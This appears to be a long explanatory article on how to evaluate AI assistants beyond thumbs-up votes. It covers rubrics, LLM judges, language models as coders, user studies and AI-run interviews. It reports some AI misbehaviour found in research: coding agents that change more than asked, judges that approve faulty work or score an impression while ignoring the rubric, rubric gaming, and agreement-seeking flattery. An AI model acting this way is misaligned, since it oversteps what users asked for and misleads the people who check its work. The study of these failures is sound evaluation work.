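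Collecting more ratings helps, but when two criteria have a correlation of 0.80, the team needs about 2.8 times as many respondents to estimate each weight as precisely as it could if the criteria were uncorrelated. It may be more honest to combine the two scales and report that the survey couldn't separate them.

A low weight can also mislead. If nearly every letter in the survey had its facts right, the ratings for facts would hardly vary, so they couldn't explain who was satisfied. But the criterion would matter a great deal if the assistant's next version got dates wrong.

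An experiment avoids both problems. The team prepares four versions of each letter, short and long, each with and without an unrequested threat, and shows each tenant one version at random. This makes threats and length unrelated, and any difference in average satisfaction comes from what the team changed. Each extra criterion doubles the number of versions, so the experiment is best saved for the two or three criteria on which the decision depends.

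### Writing the rubric

A rubric is a written list of criteria with a description of what earns each score. It can be applied by people or by an LLM judge, which is a language model that scores answers. An LLM judge can score every letter the assistant writes, including the roughly 99% that get no vote.

*Autorubric* (2026) distinguishes rubrics that give one overall score from those that score each criterion separately. An overall score would bring back the main fault of the thumbs, so the team should score its three criteria separately. "No unrequested commitments" needs only a yes or no. "The landlord can see what to do" has degrees, but a bare scale from 1 to 5 is risky because language models can give nearly everything a 3. *PersonalPlan* (2026), a study of programming tutors, describes concrete behaviour for scores of 5, 3 and 1 and leaves 2 and 4 for cases in between. Applied to the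 letters, that gives:

- **5:** the first paragraph states what the landlord must do and by when.
- **3:** the letter states both, but at least one comes after the first paragraph.
- **1:** the letter leaves out what he must do, or by when.

Raters and judges need to see the tenant's request and any documents she supplied, along with the letter. Otherwise they can't tell an unrequested threat from one she asked for.

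### Checking the judge against people

*PReMISE* (2026) treats a judge and its rubric together as a measuring instrument, so changing the rubric's wording changes what is measured, even if the model stays the same. When a judge gives high scores to answers that people reject, the remedy is to edit the rubric and test again.

To test the judge, the team could take 200 letters and ask the tenants who received them whether each one met the criteria. Two human raters and the judge then score the letters independently. Only some of the letters need scores from both raters. In *iRULER* (2026), two experts both scored 24 of 96 essays and divided the rest. The agreement between the raters indicates how much agreement to expect from the judge. If the raters reach a kappa of only 0.5 on a criterion, its wording probably needs revision before the team attributes disagreements to the judge.

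Agreement between a language model judge and human raters depends heavily on the choice of model and prompt. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) compared 17 combinations of model and prompt on 100 records of AI agents at work. Their kappa with the majority view of three people ranged from 0.21 to 0.72, while the three people agreed with one another at 0.88. But the people were sometimes wrong, and neither they nor the language models had seen the agents' tool results. A program that checked those results disagreed with the human majority in 18 cases, and a review of the results supported the program in 16 and the people in none. Human raters who see only the letter could likewise agree that a wrong move-in date looks fine.

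A judge that approves nearly everything can also have high overall agreement with people. In *Beyond Consensus* (2025), 14 language models checked one another's feedback on faulty computer programs. Most accepted more than 96% of the correct feedback but caught less than 25% of the incorrect feedback. If 90 of 100 letters are good, a judge with error rates like these would agree with people on about 89 letters but approve seven or eight of the ten bad ones. The team should therefore include plenty of bad letters in its test and report the judge's accuracy on good and bad letters separately.

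A judge that scores too high does less harm if the team only compares versions, provided that it inflates all their scores equally. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), the judge scored work that people had produced with GPT models 0.33 points higher than human raters did, and work produced with Claude models 0.16 points higher. A team choosing between assistants from two companies would have to allow for such a difference in inflation.

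The team can also quickly test whether a judge is using the rubric by reversing a criterion and checking whether the verdict reverses too. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) did this with 1,000 medical conversations. The judge correctly changed its verdict in only 17% of cases for answers from one model and 32% for answers from another. It was apparently scoring its general impression of the answer. For the tenants' assistant, the team could tell the judge that letters *should* contain unrequested threats. If the scores stay the same, the judge isn't measuring that criterion.

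### When criteria change during grading

Even a careful team will want to change its criteria once it starts grading. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) called this criteria drift in *Who Validates the Validators?*. They watched nine people who build products with language models use EvalGen, a tool that suggests criteria, collects the user's thumbs-up and thumbs-down grades, and picks the automatic checks that best match them. The task was to extract the names of well-known people and things from 100 tweets.

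Some participants added criteria when they saw a kind of bad output they hadn't imagined. Others reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them first failed any answer that contained something other than a proper noun, but after seeing how the model behaved, they wanted to pass answers in which most of the items were proper nouns. One participant said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." Another gave an answer a bad grade only to be consistent with earlier grades.

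Adding a criterion after seeing a new fault is simply learning. Relaxing one is more worrying, because the standard may drift toward whatever the model produces. It could also be a sensible correction to a rule that was too strict, and the team can't tell which from the grades alone. The team should write down the reason for each change and ask whether a tenant would accept it.

Shankar and colleagues doubt that criteria ever settle completely, and compare their participants to teachers who revise a marking scheme as essays come in. Their evidence is thin, since each participant used the tool for at most 40 minutes. The participants were also developers grading a task the researchers supplied, so the study can't show how much users' own criteria change.

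Researchers have since tried to use the drift. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) adds criteria while a model is in training, as its new answers reveal new weaknesses. Some of the added criteria discouraged gaming the rubric, for example through "over-specification and over-enumeration". *RubricCraft* (2026) draws criteria from the differences between several attempts at the same task and doesn't need a user's grades. Both methods can suggest criteria that a team hasn't thought of. But two letters can differ in many ways that tenants don't care about, so the team still has to ask tenants which differences matter.

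For the tenants' assistant, the team could grade 20 or 30 letters before settling on a rubric. One of the nine participants wished the tool had required "at least 20". If the team later changes the rubric, it should regrade the earlier letters and give the rubric a new version number. Otherwise, a score that rises from March to June may only reflect an easier rubric.

### Language models as coders

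Language models can also do some of the coding. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Qualitative Analysis with Large Language Models*, had GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, score 60 interviews with mathematics teachers on four themes, and compared the results with scores that two experts had agreed on:

| Instructions to the model | Kappa with the experts |
|---|---|
| First draft | 0.43 |
| First draft, with reasoning steps | 0.36 |
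| Refined on other interviews | 0.49 |
| Refined, with reasoning steps | 0.60 |
| Refined, with reasoning steps and a majority vote of ten runs | 0.61 |

The reasoning steps had the model find the relevant passages and compare them with the definition before choosing a score. They helped only after the researchers clarified the instructions. The vote hardly raised kappa, but a split vote is a useful sign that a person should look at the case. Even the best set-up got all four themes right in fewer than half of the interviews. On one theme, the model with refined instructions but no reasoning steps matched the experts 93% of the time, but its kappa was only 0.20, much like the rare code above.

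Newer models do better with a good codebook. In *Conduct Under Pressure* (2026), six language models labelled 198 transcripts of chatbots responding to pushy users. Their agreement with the author's labels, measured by kappa, was 0.84 to 0.91 with a codebook he had developed from transcripts and 0.68 to 0.81 with rules written beforehand. The models were the same in both cases, so the improvement came from the codebook. However, chat transcripts may be easier to code than interviews, and one person's labels are a narrow standard.

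In the study, three models also read 40 transcripts without a codebook. Together they found 90 of the 97 passages the author had marked, and they suggested codes he hadn't thought of. They were less useful for deciding which categories two readers would apply the same way. That required human labels and a person to settle disagreements.

A second model is a weaker check than a second person. In *How AI Coders Discuss, Disagree, and Reach Consensus* (Kim and Mitchell, 2026), pairs of AI coders labeled material from education, law, sociology and medicine, then debated the cases where they differed. Accuracy was higher with short codebooks and, surprisingly, after intense debates that the coders failed to resolve. Quick agreement between two models is therefore weak evidence that they are right. Unlike human coders, the models also seldom asked questions to clear up uncertainty.

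Models may also group codes too broadly. In *Designing an Auditable LLM-Supported Workflow for Qualitative Thematic Analysis* (2026), the human analyst produced more and smaller themes than the model did. If a model files the court threat under "tone", the company learns no more than it did from its tick boxes.

Many qualitative researchers object on principle to using generative AI for reflexive analysis. *We Reject the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Reflexive Qualitative Research* (Jowsey, Braun and colleagues, 2025) is a letter from 419 researchers, who argue that such analysis needs a human with a point of view to reflect on. They also object on grounds of social and environmental justice. Greenhalgh, in *Reflexive Qualitative Research and Generative AI*, shares many of these concerns but thinks they don't justify rejecting every use, and would separate AI-led analysis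 from human-led analysis. Friese, Nguyen-Trung and colleagues, in *Beyond Binary Positions* (2026), worry that a complete refusal would stop the methods from developing.

The objection is strongest where the analyst has to decide what passages mean, as with the threat and the cleaning money, and much weaker where a model applies a finished codebook to thousands of short comments. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* divided the work roughly this way, using GPT-5 and manual coding to identify 25 reasons for liking an answer and 22 for disliking one, then a smaller model to count how often each came up. The automatic scores that Liu and colleagues used for interview answers had an average correlation of 0.76 with manual scores.

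With only twelve interviews, there is little reason to have a model read the transcripts instead of a person. One person can read 300 pages in two or three days, then ask a model to look for passages she missed. A model saves more time later, when the feedback form has collected 5,000 comments. The team can label 200 of them by hand, check the model's labels against those, and have it label the other 4,800.

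## What users say they care about

A thumbs vote doesn't show which criterion the user applied, but it can still work as a warning if the thumbs-up rate falls whenever an assistant gets worse at something users care about. The rate would fall if the assistant got worse on some of the criteria users bring up in interviews, such as avoiding mistakes they can see. It would barely change for other criteria, because the user is happy with the answer when she votes and the problem appears later or affects someone else. None of the studies below collected thumbs votes, so these effects on the rate are inferred from what participants described.

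### Control and checking in programming

Early research on programming assistants found that developers could like a tool without finding it easy to work with. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which developers preferred to work with Copilot, an assistant that suggests code as they type, even though they found its code hard to understand and debug. In another study, programmers spent about a fifth of their time checking its suggestions. Thumbs-up ratings would have recorded that developers preferred Copilot, but not how much time programmers spent checking its suggestions.

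Coding agents, a newer kind of assistant, change files and run commands by themselves, which gives developers more to check. For *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025), Huang, Reyna and colleagues watched 13 experienced developers use agents for 45 minutes on tasks of their own, then interviewed each for half an hour. All 13 kept control of the work in some way, and the nine working in their own field carefully reviewed every change. Eight said agents might do more than asked, for example by creating extra files or rewriting whole sections. One disliked an agent "changing stuff without me actually understanding what's going on".

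The researchers also surveyed 99 developers, and 67 of them named a quality of the software itself as a priority, especially correctness and readability. The developers rated their enjoyment of working with agents, compared with working without them, at 5.1 out of 6, but on average they felt they had to change the agent's code about half the time. A company that looked only at votes might see that users were happy and miss how often they had to change the code. The respondents were probably more enthusiastic about AI than most developers, since the researchers recruited them through AI projects on GitHub.

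Wu and colleagues ran a larger survey of 203 people who use coding agents, with several open questions. Respondents most often stepped in while an agent worked because it had misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%), or changed more than they requested (51%). Only 34% stepped in because the agent was about to run a risky command. Many also wanted the agent to stop and ask, particularly before changing critical code (65%) or when the instructions were ambiguous (57%). A developer who steps in early may correct the agent and then give the result a thumbs up.

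Effort is also easy to miss. Most respondents (83%) said agents reduced their workload, but 63% found at least half of the ten listed supervision activities, such as reviewing code they hadn't written, very or extremely demanding. Half of respondents reported both a reduced workload and this level of demand.

The criteria that developers named depended on the question. One open question asked what would make them give agents more autonomy, and another asked for the one thing they would fix or add. Ninety people answered both:

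| What they wanted from the agent | To give it more autonomy | The one thing to fix or add |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable: gets the work right | 64% | 61% |
| Bounded: stays within permissions and safeguards | 32% | 12% |
| Observable: shows what it is doing and why | 28% | 14% |
| Reversible: lets them undo its mistakes | 13% | 9% |

Part of the difference may come from asking for only one thing. Still, a team that asked only for improvements would have heard mostly about reliability and might have concluded that few developers cared about limits. One respondent wanted it to be hard for the agent to create "a large, silent failure". Users can't vote down a failure they haven't noticed, and they don't notice that an undo button is missing until something goes wrong.

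Developers don't always use what they say they want. Many asked to see what agents do, but 64% said they often approved at least one type of agent action, such as running a command or reading a file, without looking closely. Even among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% said this.

Developers may want to check an answer even when they have no complaint about it. *How Do Developers Interact with AI?* (2026) describes developers who looked for supporting evidence before trusting a suggestion. One explained, "It's not about whether it's wrong — I just want to be sure." If the code turns out to be right, the developer may well vote thumbs up, and the company won't learn that checking it took ten minutes because the assistant gave no evidence.

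### Questions and bad news in health

Someone with a symptom often doesn't know which details matter. Partly for that reason, Sayres, Hao and colleagues at Google tested an assistant that asks questions before it answers (*Towards Better Health Conversations*, 2025). They held one-hour sessions with 33 people in three rounds. Participants discussed a health question of their own, tried two versions of an assistant on it, and compared them.

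In the first round, eight of ten people preferred a version that asked questions for at least four turns over one that answered immediately. One said it felt "more like the way it would work if you talk to a doctor". The next round included people who already knew their condition and wanted to manage it. Six preferred a version designed to ask questions, and three preferred Google's ordinary model, mostly because they liked its comprehensive answers and had less to narrow down.

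Only one person in that round directly answered the assistant's questions. Others hadn't noticed them or thought they were rhetorical, which the researchers attribute largely to the answers being long and the questions appearing in no consistent place. Yet participants said they valued the long answers, so thumbs-up ratings would have encouraged the length that hid the questions.

The researchers then put the answer and the questions in separate columns and had 130 people try this version and the ordinary one, in random order. People preferred the questioning version for its helpfulness, the relevance of its questions, its fit to their situation and its understanding of their goal, but they had no clear preference about which version to use for a future topic. A thumbs vote might have produced a tie if it works like that overall choice, or it might have favoured the questioning version, since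 people were more satisfied with its helpfulness when they rated each version separately. The trial can't separate the effect of the questions from that of the new layout, and it didn't test whether the advice was right.

More basically, votes are a poor guide to whether an assistant should ask questions before answering. A user has little reason to vote down an immediate, general answer when she can't see the better one she would have got after two questions.

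For *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Chatbots by Newly Diagnosed Cancer Patients*, Alemdar, Çolak and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 people at a hospital in Antalya, Turkey, all diagnosed within the previous six months. Patients valued quick answers and plain explanations of their test reports, mainly while they waited to see a doctor. They complained that chatbots didn't take their medical history into account and sometimes gave contradictory answers.

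They also cared about how the chatbot broke bad news. One woman learned she had cancer by uploading her biopsy report. A man with stomach cancer said his doctor would prepare him for a bad answer, but "the machine tells me that directly." A chatbot's answer frightened another woman so much that she couldn't go to bed until morning, and she no longer asks about illnesses. A thumbs down from any of these patients could mean that the answer was false, or that it was true but badly put.

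A thumbs-up rating would also have come too early, before patients had decided whether to trust the answer. Patients often felt relieved by an answer but wanted their doctor to confirm it, and one came to trust the chatbot only after several appointments at which the doctor generally said the same. However, the interviewer was an oncologist who was treating some of the participants, and the interviews took place in the clinic. This may have made participants more willing to praise doctors, although other researchers analysed the transcripts.

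### Ownership and voice in writing

Writers care about whether the finished text is still theirs. Those in *Co-Writing with AI, on Human Terms* (2025) felt more ownership when they had substantial control over what the AI contributed, and they disliked it when the AI inserted or overwrote text directly in their document. One wanted to switch off particular corrections because literary writers "break grammatical conventions all the time".

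Users can feel that a story written with an AI belongs to them even when it has lost their voice. *TombWriter* (2026), a study of writing stories with an AI, quotes a participant who said the story "was technically mine" but "my voice was lost", because the characters didn't behave as the participant had imagined. Another thought a story still belonged to the writer who had supplied the premise and characters, even if almost none of the writer's style survived. An evaluator who asked only "Does this feel like your work?" would have missed the complaint about voice.

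Writers differ in what makes a piece feel like their own. Research cited in *Where Do I 'Add the Egg'?* (2025) found that academic writers cared most about ideas and content, while creative writers cared about language and form. Freelance professionals in *Voices of Freelance Professional Writers on AI* (2025) kept their claim to authorship by revising the text and deciding what stayed in. A tool that rewrites sentences may therefore suit academics better than novelists.

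Votes on individual suggestions would be misleading here. *Where Do I 'Add the Egg'?* also cites evidence that suggesting whole paragraphs may improve the writing but makes writers feel less ownership of it. A novelist could give each paragraph a thumbs up and still end up with a chapter that doesn't sound like her. The company would have to ask her about the whole chapter, preferably after she has reread it.

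### Colleagues who receive the work

People who use an assistant at work often pass the result to someone else. For *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026), Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues interviewed 22 Microsoft employees for about an hour each. They asked for stories about great human co-workers and then about great AI tools, including what each had done and why it mattered. They also asked which qualities people wouldn't want from an AI even if it could have them, which ratings of an existing product can't show.

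The interviews produced a list of 75 qualities in four groups: benevolence, ability, cooperativeness and integrity. In a follow-up survey, 732 employees rated the qualities for a human co-worker and 802 rated them for an AI, with identical wording. Employees disagreed about whether an AI should show warmth, take initiative or take responsibility for outcomes. All of them worked at one technology company where using AI is already routine, so people elsewhere may answer differently.

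The interviews also covered what colleagues owe one another when they share work done with AI. The researchers want companies to design tools "for those who receive AI-supported work" as well as for those who produce it. They cite a survey in which 38% of American desk workers said they had received "workslop", meaning poor AI-generated work, and estimated that they spent 3.4 hours a month dealing with it. An employee may give a thumbs up to a report that took her two minutes to produce but takes her colleague an hour to sort out. Neither the colleague nor the landlord who receives the tenant's letter can rate the assistant's work.

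### Reasons for liking a political answer

The studies so far are too small, or their samples too unusual, to show how common each criterion is. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* is a larger study, but it covers only answers about divisive issues such as abortion and gun control. Its 7,434 American participants each rated four AI answers and wrote at least 60 characters about what they liked or disliked in each one, for a total of 29,736 comments.

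Some answers were the usual output of five different models. Others came from GPT-5.4, which the researchers told to argue for one side or to give both sides equal space. To extract the reasons, they proceeded as follows:

1. They averaged each participant's seven ratings of an answer on a scale from 0 to 1. They counted 0.75 or more as liking it (37% of cases) and 0.25 or less as disliking it (8%), and left out the rest.
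2. GPT-5 read a random sample of 200 comments and proposed 10 to 20 common reasons. It did this three times for the liked answers and three times for the disliked ones.
3. The researchers merged the lists by hand.
4. A smaller model marked which reasons appeared in each comment. It didn't see the AI's answer, so that it couldn't credit participants with things only the model had noticed.

The table shows some of the results, as shares of the comments on liked or disliked answers:

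| Reason | Usual answers | One-sided answers | Balanced answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Liked:* clear and concise | 82% | 87% | 72% |
| *Liked:* respectful, neutral tone | 75% | 78% | 88% |
| *Liked:* presents both sides | 29% | 14% | 66% |
| *Liked:* agrees with the participant | 24% | 36% | 10% |
| *Liked:* factually accurate | 24% | 26% | 13% |
| *Disliked:* one-sided | 49% | 60% | 45% |
| *Disliked:* oversimplified | 43% | 39% | 45% |
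| *Disliked:* ignores the participant's view or situation | 26% | 24% | 23% |
| *Disliked:* hard to follow | 10% | 6% | 20% |
| *Disliked:* false balance | 6% | 7% | 10% |

The exact percentages are somewhat doubtful. The smaller model marked an average of nearly five of the 25 reasons in each comment on the usual answers that people liked, even though a comment could be as short as a sentence, so it may have marked too many. It also found complaints of one-sidedness in 45% of comments on disliked balanced answers, although these answers gave each side a paragraph of the same length. Either participants thought the arguments for their own side were weaker, or the model mislabeled their comments. The differences between columns are more reliable because the same model marked all three.

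Participants also judged answers to other people's questions, and the researchers capped the answers at about 150 words. This may be why excessive length, the top complaint in the Chinese assistant's logs, isn't among the 22 reasons for disliking an answer.

Thumbs votes could show that people approve of an answer, but whether the balanced answer won would depend on who voted. These are the average approval scores for GPT-5.4's answers, from 0 to 1:

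| Answer | People on the liberal side of the issue | People on the conservative side |
|---|---|---|
| Argues the liberal side | 0.75 | 0.47 |
| Argues the conservative side | 0.48 | 0.74 |
| Balanced | 0.69 | 0.68 |

If half the voters come from each side, the balanced answer easily has the highest average. But if more than about 78% come from one side, the answer that argues for that side averages higher. A company with mostly liberal or mostly conservative users could therefore train its assistant to take sides just by following the votes.

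Even people on the same side of an issue can disagree about what makes a good answer. One participant praised a balanced answer because it "did not favor either viewpoint". Another, who objected to public money for private schooling, disliked a balanced answer because "there are not two sides of this coin".

### What people want from AI and from an answer

Some researchers ask much broader questions. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, published in March 2026, reports interviews with 80,508 users of Claude in 159 countries. An AI interviewer asked what they would have AI do for them if they could wave a magic wand, whether AI had ever taken a step towards that, and how its development might go against what they value. Claude then sorted the answers into categories. These were the most common:

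| What people most wanted | Share | What people feared | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To do better, more meaningful work | 19% | Unreliable AI | 27% |
| Personal growth or wellbeing | 14% | Harm to jobs and the economy | 22% |
| Help with organizing life | 14% | Loss of human autonomy | 22% |
| More free time | 11% | Declining ability to think | 16% |
| Financial independence | 10% | Weak laws and oversight | 15% |

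The two halves of the table aren't directly comparable, because Claude assigned each person one main wish but as many fears as they mentioned.

Hopes and fears often went together. Half of the participants mentioned saving time, while 18% worried that the savings were illusory, for example because they had to check the AI's work or their employer expected more. People who valued emotional support from AI were three times as likely as others to fear becoming dependent on it. Anthropic acknowledges that participants may have been more positive because they already used Claude and the interviewer asked about hopes before fears.

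Most of these wishes can't be used as criteria for judging an answer. Many people began by talking about productivity, but when the interviewer asked what it would make possible, they talked about their lives outside work. An office worker in Colombia said that AI "allowed me to cook with my mother instead of finishing tasks". That explains why she values a quick answer, but a developer can't learn from it whether her emails should be shorter or more formal. In laddering, this kind of question moves up from features to values, and a developer also needs questions that move back down to the specific qualities she wants in an answer.

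For the same reason, whether AI helps people get what they want in life doesn't measure the quality of its answers. The finding that 81% of participants said AI had taken a step towards what they wanted doesn't mean that 81% of its answers were good. A good answer also can't settle someone's worries about jobs or surveillance.

A few of the fears do apply to individual answers. Besides unreliability, 12% of people worried that AI was too restricted and 11% that it was too agreeable. Thumbs-up ratings would reveal only some of these problems. One researcher described a long series of answers that were "internally consistent, confident, and wrong in subtle but compounding ways", each of which could have earned a thumbs up at the time.

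### Which criteria recur

The last column of this table gives a judgment about whether the thumbs-up rate would fall if an assistant got worse on each criterion.

| Criterion | Who raised it | Task | Would the rate fall? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Wu and colleagues; Alemdar and colleagues; Anthropic | Programming, health, general use | Yes, for mistakes that users notice |
| Keeping to the goal | Sharma and colleagues; Wu and colleagues | Long conversations, programming | Partly, but the vote may come long after the assistant went astray |
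| Doing only what the user asked | Huang and colleagues; Wu and colleagues | Programming | Partly, because users may fix the problem before voting |
| Ease of checking | *How Do Developers Interact with AI?*; Wu and colleagues; Alemdar and colleagues | Programming, health | Rarely, if the answer looks right |
| Asking first | Sayres and colleagues; Wu and colleagues | Health, programming | Rarely, because users don't see the better answer |
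| Control | Huang and colleagues; *Co-Writing with AI, on Human Terms* | Programming, writing | Partly, when the assistant visibly takes over |
| Ownership and voice | *TombWriter*; *Where Do I 'Add the Egg'?* | Writing | Not reliably, if users vote on single passages |
| Fit with the person's situation | Sayres and colleagues; Alemdar and colleagues | Health | Partly, if the answer is obviously generic |
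| Tone | Alemdar and colleagues; *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* | Health, politics | Yes, but it may look like a complaint about content |
| Candour | Sharma and colleagues; Anthropic | General use | It may even rise |
| Balance | *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* | Politics | Only if both sides vote in sufficient numbers |
| Effort for the user | Wu and colleagues; Anthropic | Programming, general use | Partly, when the effort comes before the vote |
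| Effort for the recipient | Choudhuri and colleagues | Workplace | No, because recipients can't vote |

Users doing very different tasks say they care about reliability, control and ease of checking. The tenant objected to an unrequested legal threat, much as developers objected when their agents created files they never asked for. But the number of studies that mention a criterion is a poor measure of its importance, because researchers tend to find what they ask about. For example, Sayres and colleagues were building an assistant that asks questions, and Wu and colleagues asked directly about autonomy. If a criterion is missing from one field's studies, researchers there may simply not have asked about it.

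Votes are most likely to mislead about candour. People complain about flattery when an interviewer asks about AI in general, yet participants said they liked some political answers partly because they agreed with them, especially when the answers were one-sided. They may dislike flattery in principle but fail to recognize it when the assistant agrees with them.

Other criteria depend more on the task. Voice matters to a novelist but may hardly matter to a tenant who wants her deposit back. Gentleness matters when the news is a cancer diagnosis, but a developer reading an error message probably cares more about what caused the error.

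People doing the same task can differ even more. Wu and colleagues asked developers how independently they let agents work on 11 activities, from planning to testing. Differences between developers accounted for 28% of the variation in their answers, and differences between activities for only 2%. Even in testing, where agents got the most freedom, 12% of developers supervised them closely. A company that sets one level of autonomy for testing and another for planning would therefore serve many users poorly.

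Users sometimes want opposite things. Some want the assistant to ask questions before answering, while others want the answer immediately. Some want a long, thorough reply, while others vote it down for being too long. Employees disagree about how warm an assistant should be, and readers of political answers disagree about whether those answers should present both sides.

A design can sometimes offer both. Sayres and colleagues tried to do this by showing the answer and the questions in separate columns. Of the 11 people whose preferences they report from that round of interviews, six preferred two columns, four preferred a single column, and one had no preference.

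## Interviews conducted by an AI

A team can learn from twelve interviews why some tenants dislike a letter, but not how many others feel the same. An AI interviewer, a language model that asks open questions and follows up on the answers, can talk to thousands of users at any hour and in many languages. The main worry is that these conversations will be shallow.

### How an AI interview works

The team starts with a decision and an interview guide, as it would for human interviewers. A model can draft the guide, but people should edit it. In *Can AI interview?*, Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026) wrote the main questions themselves and had the model add only the follow-ups. One part of their system checked whether the participant had already answered a question, another reworded the next question to fit earlier answers, and a third wrote the follow-ups.

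The interviewer also needs access to the conversation it is asking about. Liu and colleagues built an interviewer called CLUE that received the user's whole chat with an assistant and started asking questions as soon as the chat ended. Such an interviewer could ask a tenant about the threat of court action minutes after she read it, whereas a human researcher might call days later. An early version of CLUE sometimes probed too much, so the researchers limited it to two follow-ups per question.

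After the interviews, a language model can sort the answers by topic, score them and group similar comments. People need to check a sample of this work, as with any transcripts a model has coded. In *AI Conversational Interviewing* (2026), two trained researchers coded answers by hand to test the machine's coding.

The team should also test the interviewer before users talk to it. For the same study, research assistants posed as awkward respondents and noted the interviewer's faults on a checklist. *InterviewPlayground* (Ivey, Liang and colleagues, 2026) used language models to play the participants, then checked the results against interviews with 450 real people. Across five AI interviewers and three topics, the simulations predicted most measures of the real interviews well, with an average correlation of 0.86. They were worse at predicting how comfortable people felt (0.60). Simulated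 participants told the interviewer when a question bothered them, but real people often said nothing until a survey afterwards. A pilot with real users therefore needs a button for reporting a bad question and a few questions about the interview.

### What CLUE found

Liu and colleagues ran CLUE in December 2024 and January 2025 with workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each worker chatted for 10 to 15 minutes, on any topic, with one of six models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Llama 3 70B, DeepSeek-V3 or DeepSeek-R1. Workers weren't told which model they were using. CLUE, which ran on GPT-4o, then interviewed each worker for about eight minutes. All six models are now far behind the best ones, so the study's method is more useful than its findings about them.

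The researchers collected 1,989 sessions and kept 1,206, or 61%. Another model removed sessions that were incomplete or made no sense, and those in which the worker seemed to have used a chatbot to answer. In a check of 120 sessions, this filter had a precision of 91% and a recall of 72%. If these rates held for all the sessions, nearly a quarter of those kept should also have been removed.

CLUE was supposed to cover six topics in every interview. In the sample that people checked, it covered them 74% of the time on average:

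| Topic | Share of interviews that covered it |
|---|---|
| General thoughts | 90% |
| A rating from 1 to 5 | 84% |
| Possible improvements | 81% |
| Whether the model understood the request | 80% |
| Whether it met the user's needs | 70% |
| Whether its answers were credible | 37% |

The low figure for credibility matters because thumbs votes already miss mistakes that users don't notice. A team that used CLUE to learn whether users trust its assistant would have no answer from most of them. The team could fix this by having a program check for remaining topics before letting the interview end.

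CLUE probed in more than half of the interviews and asked an average of about 1.3 follow-up questions. People wrote only about 88 words per interview, or fewer than ten per reply. In a published sample interview, CLUE asks whether the chatbot understood the user's questions, the user replies "Yes I do", and CLUE moves on, even though it had been instructed to probe after a bare yes or no.

Even so, participants made requests in the interviews that no list had suggested to them. They wanted shorter answers, more recent information and pictures. Some liked seeing DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, while others wanted to be able to hide it.

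### A rating of 4.58 and remarks worth 1.97

These are the interviews mentioned earlier, in which users rated the models 4.58 out of 5 but made general remarks that a language model scored at only 1.97 out of 3. To compare the two, we can convert each to a scale from 0 to 1 by subtracting 1 and dividing by the distance between the lowest and highest scores. The rating becomes (4.58 − 1) / 4 = 0.90, and the remarks become (1.97 − 1) / 2 = 0.49. The remarks on specific topics fall in between:

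| What users gave or discussed | Original score | From 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall rating | 4.58 out of 5 | 0.90 |
| Whether the model understood them | 2.60 out of 3 | 0.80 |
| Credibility | 2.36 out of 3 | 0.68 |
| Whether it met their needs | 2.29 out of 3 | 0.65 |
| General remarks | 1.97 out of 3 | 0.49 |

The gap between 0.90 and 0.49 probably overstates how much criticism the ratings missed. The two scores measure different things, since a person can be satisfied with a chat and still have plenty to criticize when asked for her thoughts. The scoring model also used only three grades. One participant found the chatbot helpful and its answers good, if a bit wordy. The participant could easily rate that chat 4 out of 5 while the model gave it 2 out of 3, or "mediocre".

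Sorting errors may have added to the gap. Only 71% of the exchanges that the model filed under general remarks belonged there. If many of the others were suggestions for improvement, they would have pulled the score down. The ratings may also be too high, because the participants were paid workers who needed a 99% approval record to take part and may not have wanted to seem difficult.

These problems don't fully explain the order of the models. The two DeepSeek models had the best scores for general remarks and the worst ratings from users. If people were just being generous, every model's rating would rise and the order would stay the same. But Liu and colleagues warn that their scores aren't sensitive enough to rank the models, so the reversal is only weak evidence that ratings and remarks measure different things.

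In Levin (2026), *Positive Ratings, Hidden Concerns*, employees at a consulting firm filled in a survey and then discussed the same themes with an AI voice interviewer. In 20% to 41% of 44 sessions, depending on what counts as a favourable rating, an employee rated something favourably and then raised a substantial concern about it. The share may be lower for an AI assistant, because employees have more to fear from criticizing their employer than users have from criticizing a chatbot. To measure it for the tenants' assistant, the team could count how many people who gave a letter a thumbs up then describe a fault in it in an interview.

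Users should vote before the interview, because the interview may change their opinions. Ohio State University's *AI Interviews Deepen Survey Responses But May Also Shape Opinions* describes a study in which people's views on immigration and tariffs became slightly more polarized after an AI asked them to justify their answers. A tenant who has spent ten minutes explaining what annoyed her may likewise rate the letter lower than she would have before the interview.

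### Anthropic Interviewer

In December 2025, Anthropic announced an interviewer that runs on Claude. Anthropic (2025) describes three stages:

1. **Planning.** Claude drafts questions and a conversation plan from the research goals, and researchers edit them.
2. **Interviewing.** Claude holds a conversation of 10 to 15 minutes with each participant and adapts its questions to the answers.
3. **Analysis.** Claude and a researcher go through the transcripts for answers to the research questions, and a separate AI tool finds common themes and counts them.

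The company tried the tool on 1,250 professionals from crowdwork sites: 1,000 from the general workforce, 125 scientists and 125 people in creative work. All of them had a main job other than crowdwork. The company later used the tool for its study of 80,508 Claude users.

In the general group, 86% said AI saved them time, but 69% mentioned the stigma of using it at work and 55% were anxious about its effect on their future. One fact-checker told the interviewer, "I don't tell anyone my process". A company would have trouble learning this from chat logs or votes. Trust and reliability were the main barrier in 79% of interviews with scientists. All 125 creative workers wanted to stay in control of their work, yet many described times when the AI had made the creative decisions, including one artist who put the split at "60% AI, 40% my ideas".

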